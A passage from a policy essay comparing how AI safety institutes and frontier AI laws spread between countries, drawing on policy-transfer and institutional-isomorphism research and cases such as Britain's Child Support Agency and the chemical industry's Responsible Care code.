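| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city in the state had the law | About three times as high |
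| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, and whether it banned local ones | 26% lower with a state law, 94% lower with a ban |

The competition measure reflects the fear that smokers will eat in the next town. If a small town and a city five times its size both lack a restaurant law, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2, because the town has more customers to lose.

These results come from testing one mechanism at a time. When Shipan and Volden put all four in the same model, a bigger neighbour's law raised a city's odds of adopting one by only about 58%. Much of what had looked like imitation was learning from cities across the state. The effects of state laws hardly changed.

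The researchers also tested whether the effects lasted. A city that only wants to resemble its neighbour should act quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence that a law works stays useful for years. When they looked at what other cities had done two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by almost half, and the learning and competition effects fell by less than a quarter. Small cities also imitated more. A bigger neighbour's law raised the odds of adopting one by 59% for a city of 50,000 people and by 34% for a city of 500,000.

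The weakest part of the study is its measure of learning, which shows only that a city had the opportunity to learn. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by arguing that antismoking laws worked and cities rarely repealed them, so wide adoption was a reasonable sign of success. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI rules, and there are far too few of them for this kind of statistical analysis. But one can still ask what a regulator that borrowed a rule could have known at the time, how quickly it acted, and whether it adapted the rule.

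### The spread of AI safety institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute was the model for later bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It began in April 2023 as a government taskforce on advanced models and became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

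Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, group the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three concentrated on testing the most advanced models, and also did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other countries. Other governments changed the design more, as the position in October 2024 shows:

| Body | Main work | Reported funding |
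|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Testing, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Testing, standards | $10 million for 2024–25 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Testing, standards | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, testing | €46.5 million to set up |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
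| Canada AI Safety Institute | Testing | C$50 million |
| France AI Evaluation Center | Research, innovation, testing | Unclear |

The sums cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The British institute had dozens of researchers at the time, and the American one had about a dozen staff. The British institute belonged to the technology ministry, and the American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which may explain why the American institute put more emphasis on standards.

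The first countries to copy Britain's institute can't have been drawing lessons in Rose's sense, because there were hardly any results to study yet. The United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain, and Japan followed in February 2024. Both could have learned from the British taskforce how to recruit experts, but not whether an institute made AI safer.

Singapore and France adapted the idea more. Singapore gave the work to a centre it already had, and France put innovation alongside safety. The EU's AI Office is a weaker example of borrowing from Britain, because the EU had been designing its own AI governance since 2021.

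Governments also had a diplomatic reason to create an AI safety institute, which gave them someone to send to meetings of the institutes' international network. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, ten members founded the network in May 2024. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* left Australia, Canada, South Korea and two others out of its 2024 comparison because they had joined without announcing much detail about their plans. Joining that way looks more like imitation than learning, although a government can reasonably join a network in order to learn.

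Countries that set up AI safety institutes later had more existing ones to study. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reported that India was consulting the public about an institute by October 2024. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists Germany, Brazil and Israel in a second wave. Australia eventually committed A$29.9 million to an institute, according to the personal blog hey.paris.

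#### Access to models

The most valuable part of the British institute, its access to new models before release, is also the hardest to copy. In 2023, the government obtained promises of this access, including one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and the institute has since tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Another government can reproduce the institute's structure in a few months, but would still need developers' consent to test their models. Britain helps by letting invited foreign partners run standardised tests on its platform, though they then depend on Britain as well as on the developers.

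Voluntary access can also fail when it is most needed. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix. The British institute was unable to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute had no legal power to make OpenAI delay the release.

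### What the new names changed

In early 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States followed in June, renaming its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI safety summits also changed names, becoming the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, links the new names to a political shift from safety towards investment and adoption.

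The new names changed the institutes' work less than critics expected. By mid-2026, America's CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could test models from five developers before release, though the personal site hey.paris argues that CAISI now mainly helps AI systems reach the market faster. Britain's institute added work on AI-enabled cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI to its original testing. Its website now lists more than 100 technical staff, according to another personal site, veda.ng.

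The American expansion doesn't seem to have come from studying Britain. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House then briefly considered requiring government review of such models, but in June it settled on a voluntary arrangement. Two governments can adopt similar policies because the same event alarmed them both. Shipan and Volden tried to rule out such coincidences by controlling for each city's own circumstances, but a handful of countries is too few to do this properly.

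### How the frontier AI laws differ

CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. Almost all of them require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess the risks of their models, and reduce those risks. The nine differ mostly in the details. The California and New York penalties below come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), and the European penalty comes from the AI Act.

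| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Signatories must have one | Developers must publish and follow one | Developers must publish and follow one | Developers must have one |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
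| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Required |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Can apply to evaluators as well |

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance some other way.

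Different jurisdictions are strictest on different points. New York has the shortest general deadline, Illinois has the firmest rule on audits, and the EU covers the most models and harms. European duties start at models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's and New York's start at ten times that number. The full duties in those two states apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

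Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more above the European one. The American count is probably too low because outsiders have to estimate how much computing power developers used. None of the three models was Anthropic's, yet Anthropic publishes a compliance document that closely follows SB 53.

The laws also set different thresholds for harm. In the American laws, catastrophic risk starts at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU counts a single death or a serious cyber breach as a serious incident. This may be why OpenAI notified the EU of the attack on Hugging Face, while California officials thought the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

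Illinois's audit rule requires evaluators to write a report and identify where a developer has broken the rules, and they can face penalties if they don't. CSIS warns that this may discourage independent researchers, many of whom work in small organisations.

### What moved from one law to the next

Several provisions can be followed from one text to another:

| Provision | Earlier source | What happened to it |
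|---|---|---|
| A threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | California and New York used it |
| A minimum revenue of $500 million | SB 53 | New York and a Massachusetts bill adopted it |
| Counting 50 deaths as a catastrophe, where earlier bills had 100 | SB 53 | New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill adopted it |
| Loss of control as a listed risk | SB 53 | New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill adopted it |
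| The ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047, California's earlier bill | The later state bills left it out |
| A ban on deploying models that are too risky | An early version of RAISE | New York removed it |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the bill, then wrote the much lighter SB 53. California therefore drew a lesson from its own failure, as Rose says governments often do.

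California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York borrowed many of its terms for RAISE, which the governor signed that December. Because SB 53 didn't take effect until 1 January 2026, New York's legislators could not have known whether it made anyone safer. They did know that it had survived the companies' objections and that a governor who had vetoed its predecessor had signed it. Shipan and Volden note that officials who only want to know how to get a policy passed can learn everything relevant as soon as another government adopts it.

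CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it once it existed. But the effect has limits. Illinois kept compulsory outside evaluation, which California and New York both dropped in the face of industry opposition.

CSIS doubts that European and American rules are similar because the EU exported its own. It thinks the frameworks developed together because the same people and companies worked on several of them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of its transparency group and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. People like them can explain why a provision failed elsewhere, which the text of a statute doesn't show. They can also bring the same assumptions to each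 place, so agreement between jurisdictions is weaker evidence for a rule than it seems.

#### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed restricting federal funding for states with burdensome ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the order generally can't override those laws without an act of Congress.

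If Congress does act, the antismoking study suggests the effect could be large, since state bans on local antismoking laws cut the odds of a new one by 94%. Tobacco companies sought those bans. But the threat of a ban can have the opposite effect. North Carolina gave its towns three months to pass antismoking rules before a ban took effect, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the time before. New York's Senate may have felt some of the same urgency in June 2025, when it passed RAISE while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

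*Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) examines whether local laws make action by a higher government more likely (a snowball effect) or less likely, by relieving the pressure for it. Early signs suggest that state AI laws are making federal action more likely. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, takes its main duties for frontier developers from state laws. It would also bar states from regulating AI development for three years.

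An accident can also revive a provision that legislators have abandoned. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow or shut off their systems. State legislators had dropped a similar idea after SB 1047.

### How company practice became law

Most of the duties these laws share require things that leading developers already did under their own safety frameworks. California then made it a legal duty to publish and follow a framework. Some people intended voluntary practices to shape the law in this way. Zhang and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2024 that voluntary commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation. In 2025, while the state bills were under discussion, Anthropic proposed a transparency framework for legislators to use.

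When a law requires what several companies already do, legislators can be fairly sure that the duty is practical. The law also reaches developers that had not volunteered, and adds penalties and incident reports. Eight of the twenty companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so by December 2025, so even a requirement to keep that promise would change some companies' behaviour.

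A law that requires existing safety practices also suits the companies that adopted them first. A developer that already has a safety framework and a safety team pays little to comply, while a competitor without them has to set them up. The leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to support such a law, whether or not they also think it is right.

The disadvantage is that companies largely decide what the law requires of them. SB 53 makes a developer follow its own framework, but lets it choose most of the thresholds and safeguards. A developer that weakens its framework therefore weakens its legal duty. Zhang and colleagues treat Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause as a reason to put such commitments into law. But SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. To prevent such a change, a law would have to specify when a developer must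 stop, and New York removed its provision on this.

The decision about whether to release a model can be left to the company that built it. Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public, and CSIS points out that no authority could have forced it to withhold the model.

The EU's Code leaves companies less freedom because it holds their frameworks to the state of the art. But if regulators judge the state of the art by what companies already do, they will still be copying the industry, and SaferAI's low scores suggest that current practice would be a weak legal standard.

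### Could safety frameworks work in China?

China, unlike California and New York, already requires a government check before release. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. The assessment mostly concerns content and consumer protection. A model must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks of this kind.

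Chinese authorities have also started to plan for AI disasters. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A non-binding government framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. The framework recommends testing for this with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions that Western researchers had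 already published.

Regulators seem to borrow one another's tests more easily than their institutions, because a laboratory in Shanghai can run the same questions as one in London without having the same laws. In a November 2025 report, a government-affiliated research institute in China referred to British, European and company risk frameworks. It also assessed fifteen Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high risk.

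Company practice has changed less. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models before release, and five more signed an updated version the following July. But none of the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Some may test privately, as DeepSeek reportedly has.

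#### The proposal

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, suggest making safety frameworks part of the country's emergency system. That system has four phases, and frameworks would mainly serve the first two:

| Phase | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and plan safeguards for each one |
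| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test regularly to see whether a model is approaching a threshold |
| Response and rescue | Developers restrict or withdraw the model and report to the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Developers investigate without assigning blame, update their safeguards and rehearse past incidents |

Regulators would add two requirements to the existing registration process. A developer would have to submit a framework with several thresholds above its current model's abilities, and the model would have to go through tests for catastrophic risks, such as those from the Shanghai laboratory. These risks would not be entirely new to regulators, since a February 2024 draft of the technical requirements had already told developers to watch for AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons.

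The proposal follows good practice in policy transfer because it is designed to give the borrowed policy a function in the Chinese system. A Western framework is mainly a public promise that outsiders can hold the company to. A Chinese one would be part of a registration application, which officials could refuse if the framework was inadequate. That would give it more force, but the result would depend on whether officials could judge a threshold for biological risk as confidently as they judge political content.

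Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests to the sensors that warn China of earthquakes. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay its product, whereas the earthquake agency gains nothing by missing a tremor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies that audit themselves may underreport problems and that government-led systems can become rigid.

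Chinese regulators have shown that they can respond quickly after a technology spreads. When companies and local governments rushed to use the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026, central authorities restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security. These restrictions belonged to the response phase and did not depend on any developer's thresholds. The main test of the proposal would be whether a regulator held back a popular Chinese model because of a risk that had not yet caused harm.

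### What regulators can see

The EU has the strongest formal powers to inspect developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing or for giving misleading answers. According to veda.ng, the AI Office's inspection powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there is little record yet of how it uses them.

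California relies more on what developers send in. Besides reporting incidents, large developers must regularly give the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries cover a period that system cards often miss, when staff are using a model before its release. The office does not test the models itself.

Neither arrangement automatically helps another regulator. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. New York could use the summaries to learn roughly how many incidents occurred, but not much about how a particular safeguard failed.

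The US federal government has kept even its review procedure private. In August 2026, it completed a framework under which developers can voluntarily let the government review a model's cybersecurity abilities for up to 30 days before release. Officials explained the framework to companies at a closed meeting on 4 August and did not plan to publish it, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. ajsai's *What Frontier Agents Do When the Guardrails Come Off* names Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI among those present.

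Some details of the framework have come out anyway. It initially applied only to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. By 12 August, the White House was reportedly planning to include open-weight models once they became capable enough. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months in 2025.

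It is less clear how voluntary the framework is in practice. The government had already used export controls to restrict access to particular models, so a company that declined a review might reasonably worry about the consequences. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework itself gives officials the power to restrict access.

The tests may need to stay secret, but that doesn't justify withholding the rules on who decides, what evidence they consider, and what happens if a model does badly. Senate Democrats called for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the document. Until someone publishes it, a foreign government could copy the 30-day limit but not the procedure that makes those 30 days useful. Until then, the companies at the meeting will also know more about American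 policy than the regulators who might want to learn from it.

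## When does copying keep the form and lose the substance?

A government that copied Washington's 30-day limit for reviewing AI models, without the unpublished procedure behind it, would have what looked like a safety review. Voters and companies could see that reviews took place, but not whether the reviews could catch a dangerous model. Organisations sometimes settle for this kind of copy even when they understand the original, because a practice that only looks effective can bring them most of the same rewards.

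### Why organisations adopt structures they barely use

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, rules and procedures because others regard them as proper, whether or not they improve the work. A company with a safety department looks responsible to investors, courts and customers. Sociologists call this standing legitimacy. It helps the company raise money and protects it from criticism when something goes wrong.

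An adopted structure can also get in the way of the work. Organisations often deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping the structure visible while staff work much as before. Managers leave goals vague, avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. This doesn't require anyone to lie. Everyone at an AI company could sincerely believe that its safety framework governs releases, while the product team sets the dates and nobody checks them against the framework.

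DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, which they called institutional isomorphism. They identified three pressures:

- Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to have a safety framework.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When nobody knows what works, copying a respected organisation is easier to defend than inventing something. Several developers wrote frameworks before anyone knew how well Anthropic's worked.
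- Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share ideas about good practice and take them from job to job. The small group of people who test AI models for a living probably has this effect.

All three pressures can spread a practice without anyone checking whether it works. They can also spread useful practices, so a close resemblance between two companies' frameworks doesn't show that either lacks substance.

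### How imitation can stop an organisation improving

In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) studied governments that keep reforming on paper without getting better at running schools, managing public money or registering land. They estimate that at their current pace, countries such as Haiti and Liberia would take hundreds of years to match Singapore's administrative capability. One cause they identify is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of successful ones, which hides its failure to do the job.

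An organisation can earn legitimacy by getting results or by adopting a model that worked elsewhere. If outsiders can't easily measure the results, the second way is much easier. Managers then reward staff for following the imported rules. Someone who tries a better method takes a risk for no reward, and a method that looks unfamiliar may even count against the organisation. Staff therefore never learn how to do the work well. *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) adds that when money and approval keep coming without better performance, there is no pressure to improve.

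A company can gain more by writing a safety rule and not carrying it out if it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule brings a company goodwill worth 10 units, and costs 1 unit to write and another 6 to carry out. A company that carries out the rule gains 3. A company that only writes it gains 9, but loses 20 if someone finds out. If the chance of being found out is q, the expected gain from only writing the rule is 9 − 20q, which is more than 3 when q is below 30%.

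Doubling the penalty lowers that figure to 15%. It falls to 10% if the penalty stays at 20 but carrying out the rule saves the company 4 units, perhaps by preventing accidents on its own premises. Outside checks, penalties and the company's own interest can therefore partly replace one another.

Pritchett and his co-authors describe a second cause of failure, premature load-bearing, in which a new organisation gets more work than it can handle. It then fails in public and loses support it needed to improve.

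Some practices work even when the people copying them don't understand why. Handwashing reduces infection whether or not people know the reason, and an encryption standard protects a company's model weights whether or not its executives understand the mathematics. But deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release takes judgement, which a company can't get by copying a document.

An organisation can also do the job without the usual form. The Netherlands pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice instead of running one large centralised service, and they still perform at or slightly above the average for rich countries. Likewise, a developer without a rival's committee may have another way of making the same decision.

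#### Starting from a local problem

Andrews and colleagues propose a remedy, problem-driven iterative adaptation, that has four parts. An organisation starts from a problem its own people have identified, instead of a solution that worked elsewhere. Its leaders allow staff to experiment and depart from the plan. Staff get quick feedback on each attempt and adjust. The people who have to carry out the reform help design it, along with others whose support it needs.

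A developer whose staff released a model before finishing a required evaluation could copy a rival's audit rule, or it could first find out why the evaluation was late. If the testers had received the final model only two days before launch, the company might block releases until the head of testing had signed off, and see what happened at the next launch. If managers then pressed for hasty signatures, it could set a minimum testing period. With a major release roughly every 110 days, the company could try three versions of the rule in a year, and might end up with one unlike anything in a rival's framework.

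The method works less well for catastrophic risks, because it depends on frequent feedback. A developer can learn quickly whether tests finish on time, but it can't compare ways of preventing a biological attack by counting how many attacks follow each one. It has to learn from drills and near misses. Outsiders would also find arrangements that each developer designed for itself harder to compare than twelve frameworks with similar headings.

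### Britain's Child Support Agency

Britain's Child Support Agency opened in April 1993 to make absent parents, mostly fathers, help pay for raising their children. Courts had previously set these payments case by case, and most lone parents received nothing regularly. Ministers drew on American practice, particularly Wisconsin's. Dolowitz and Marsh use the agency as an example of failed policy transfer.

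Britain copied the idea of a standard formula and a public body to trace parents and collect money. It also copied the practice of cutting benefits for mothers who refused to help find the father without good reason. But it left out or changed several features:

| | American practice | Britain in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Wisconsin took a fixed share of the parent's income: 17% for one child, 25% for two | A formula that could require 100 or more pieces of information |
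| Exceptions | Judges could depart from the standard amount | None at first |
| Collection | Employers routinely deducted payments from wages | The agency usually ordered deductions only after a parent had failed to pay |
| Families on benefits | Could keep up to the first $50 a month | Lost a pound of Income Support for every pound received |

Each change caused predictable trouble. Staff took a long time to work through the formula and made many mistakes. The agency billed some fathers in full even though they had given up their share of the family home in an earlier settlement. Mothers on Income Support had little reason to cooperate, because the money went to the Treasury. The government had also told the agency to save £530 million in benefits in its first year, which it failed to do.

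The agency's first chief executive resigned in 1994, and Parliament allowed exceptions the following year. From 2003, new cases used a simple percentage much like Wisconsin's, but the computer system introduced with it worked badly. By the time the government decided to replace the agency in 2006, parents owed more than £3 billion in maintenance.

This case is a better example of premature load-bearing, and of a borrower copying the most visible parts of a programme, than of isomorphic mimicry, because the agency was really trying to collect the money. We also can't be sure that the missing parts caused the failure. Britain eventually adopted the simpler formula and the agency still failed, so poor computers and management may have mattered just as much.

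The agency's failures were obvious because parents who received wrong bills complained to their members of Parliament, and legislators began changing the system within two years. A borrowed programme can fail for much longer if its mistakes don't give anyone a clear reason to complain.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The American Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, which began in Canada, in 1989. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of chemical companies rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990.

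Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices on pollution, worker safety, emergencies and other subjects. It required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code.

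King and Lenox asked whether such a code could work without penalties. It might work through DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, since companies could shame the worst performers, come to share higher standards and teach one another better methods. But companies might also join for the reputation and do nothing.

#### Did members pollute less?

American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which made it possible to check. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry:

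relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for that size and branch

A positive figure means that a plant is dirtier than similar plants. Members of the association had higher figures than non-members when the code began, and they improved more slowly from then until 1996. When King and Lenox instead looked at how firms changed after joining or leaving, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. None of their comparisons showed members improving faster.

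Even so, the industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the companies that hadn't joined. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. If those that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to reduce, they would have improved slowly with or without the code. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the code's effect from this difference between companies by comparing plants with the same owner. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because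 it has already done some of the work. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join should isolate the effect of membership.

Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution for a given plant size. Some versions of the analysis found an increase of 7–9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and found that membership in Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. The method assumes that Dow doesn't transfer cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, which is debatable. But if it did, the error would probably make Responsible Care look better than it was.

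#### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which paired members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even on the lower figure, they estimated savings of $180 million a year.

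The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the code can't have been purely for show. The contrast may exist because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and stops production, while neighbours suffer most of the harm from pollution. Companies may have carried out the parts of the code that served their own interests.

#### What outside certification changed

The association announced a new system in 2002 and introduced compulsory certification by independent auditors in 2005. Auditors had to visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

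*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, between 1995 and 2010. In preliminary results, members' emissions fell relative to the other plants'. However, members still polluted more than the other plants, and their emissions didn't start falling faster.

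The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether it had reached a particular level of emissions. This may explain the weak effect, because a company can be certified for having a system that its staff use, even if it chooses an easy goal.

### Can an empty form gain substance?

A company that adopts a rule for appearances may later find it hard to ignore. The people it hires to run the new procedure want it to matter, and critics can hold the company to a specific promise. On this view, an empty rule can become a real one, and ridiculing it too soon might discourage companies from making any promises.

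Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) similarly found in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* that governments that ratified human rights treaties often treated their citizens no better afterwards, and sometimes worse. But countries with closer links to international campaign groups tended to improve, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that the treaties gave those groups leverage.

When researchers publicised the pollution findings about Responsible Care in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its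 promise.

The association made the change partly because of criticism, but it also needed a stricter code to make membership worthwhile. Vidovic and her co-authors report that laws covered 13% of the code's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so members could no longer use it to show that they did more than the law required.

A safety code can become stronger or weaker when it is copied. According to *Voluntary Codes*, the American and Australian versions of Responsible Care were arguably stronger than Canada's in some respects, but in many other countries a company could belong to the national chemical association without adopting the code.

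Outside certification took sixteen years to introduce, and critics might never have made their case without emissions data that the government forced companies to publish. AI developers have no equivalent duty to publish figures that would show whether they follow their frameworks. Their written promises have still helped critics, who could fault Anthropic for not fully defining its next safety level only because it had promised to. Anthropic did not restore that promise in response to the criticism.

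### Did AI companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, the first large group of promises from AI companies to a government. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

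Several results show companies doing better on form than on substance:

| What the company showed | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| The forum shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its trust and safety team has adequate resources or authority | 2 |

All sixteen got the first point by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Joining was easy, and Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members used the consortium to discuss risks.

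The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies made no models that produce either, and generally got these points automatically. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, at 17%. (The paper also gives this figure as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three criteria.)

A low score may only mean that a company disclosed little, and even companies with high scores might have done the same things without making the promise. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The evidence stops in 2024, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

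Safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, but their wording is often still too vague to predict what a company will do or to show afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies develop their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

### Testing a promise to pause

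Consider a rule that many developers now have in some form. If a model crosses a capability threshold and the company can't make it safe enough, the company must pause the model's development or release. Five questions help to show whether such a rule has any substance:

| Question | A rule with substance | An empty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order the pause? | A named person or body with the final say | "Leadership", after weighing all the factors |
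| With what resources? | Enough staff, computing power and time to finish the tests first | Tests that end after the decision |
| Has it ever changed a decision? | A dated record of a test result, followed by a delay or new safeguards | Every model passes, or the threshold moves |
| Who can check? | An outsider who sees both the tests and the decision | Only the company |
| What happens on breach? | A penalty larger than the gain from going ahead | A revised framework |

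#### Who can order it, and with what resources?

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and that it isn't clear who has a final decision or a veto. Anthropic and OpenAI were clearer than most about who decides. But both gave a large say to their top executives, who have much to lose from a delay.

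Public documents reveal even less about resources. Anthropic's framework describes the role of its risk executive in detail, but it doesn't show how many people run the tests or whether they have enough time. A company could address this by publishing the size of its testing team and the dates when it finished each test, made its release decision and began using the model internally. The dates matter because some of OpenAI's tests ended only after broad internal use had begun, too late to help decide whether to start it.

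#### Has it ever changed a decision?

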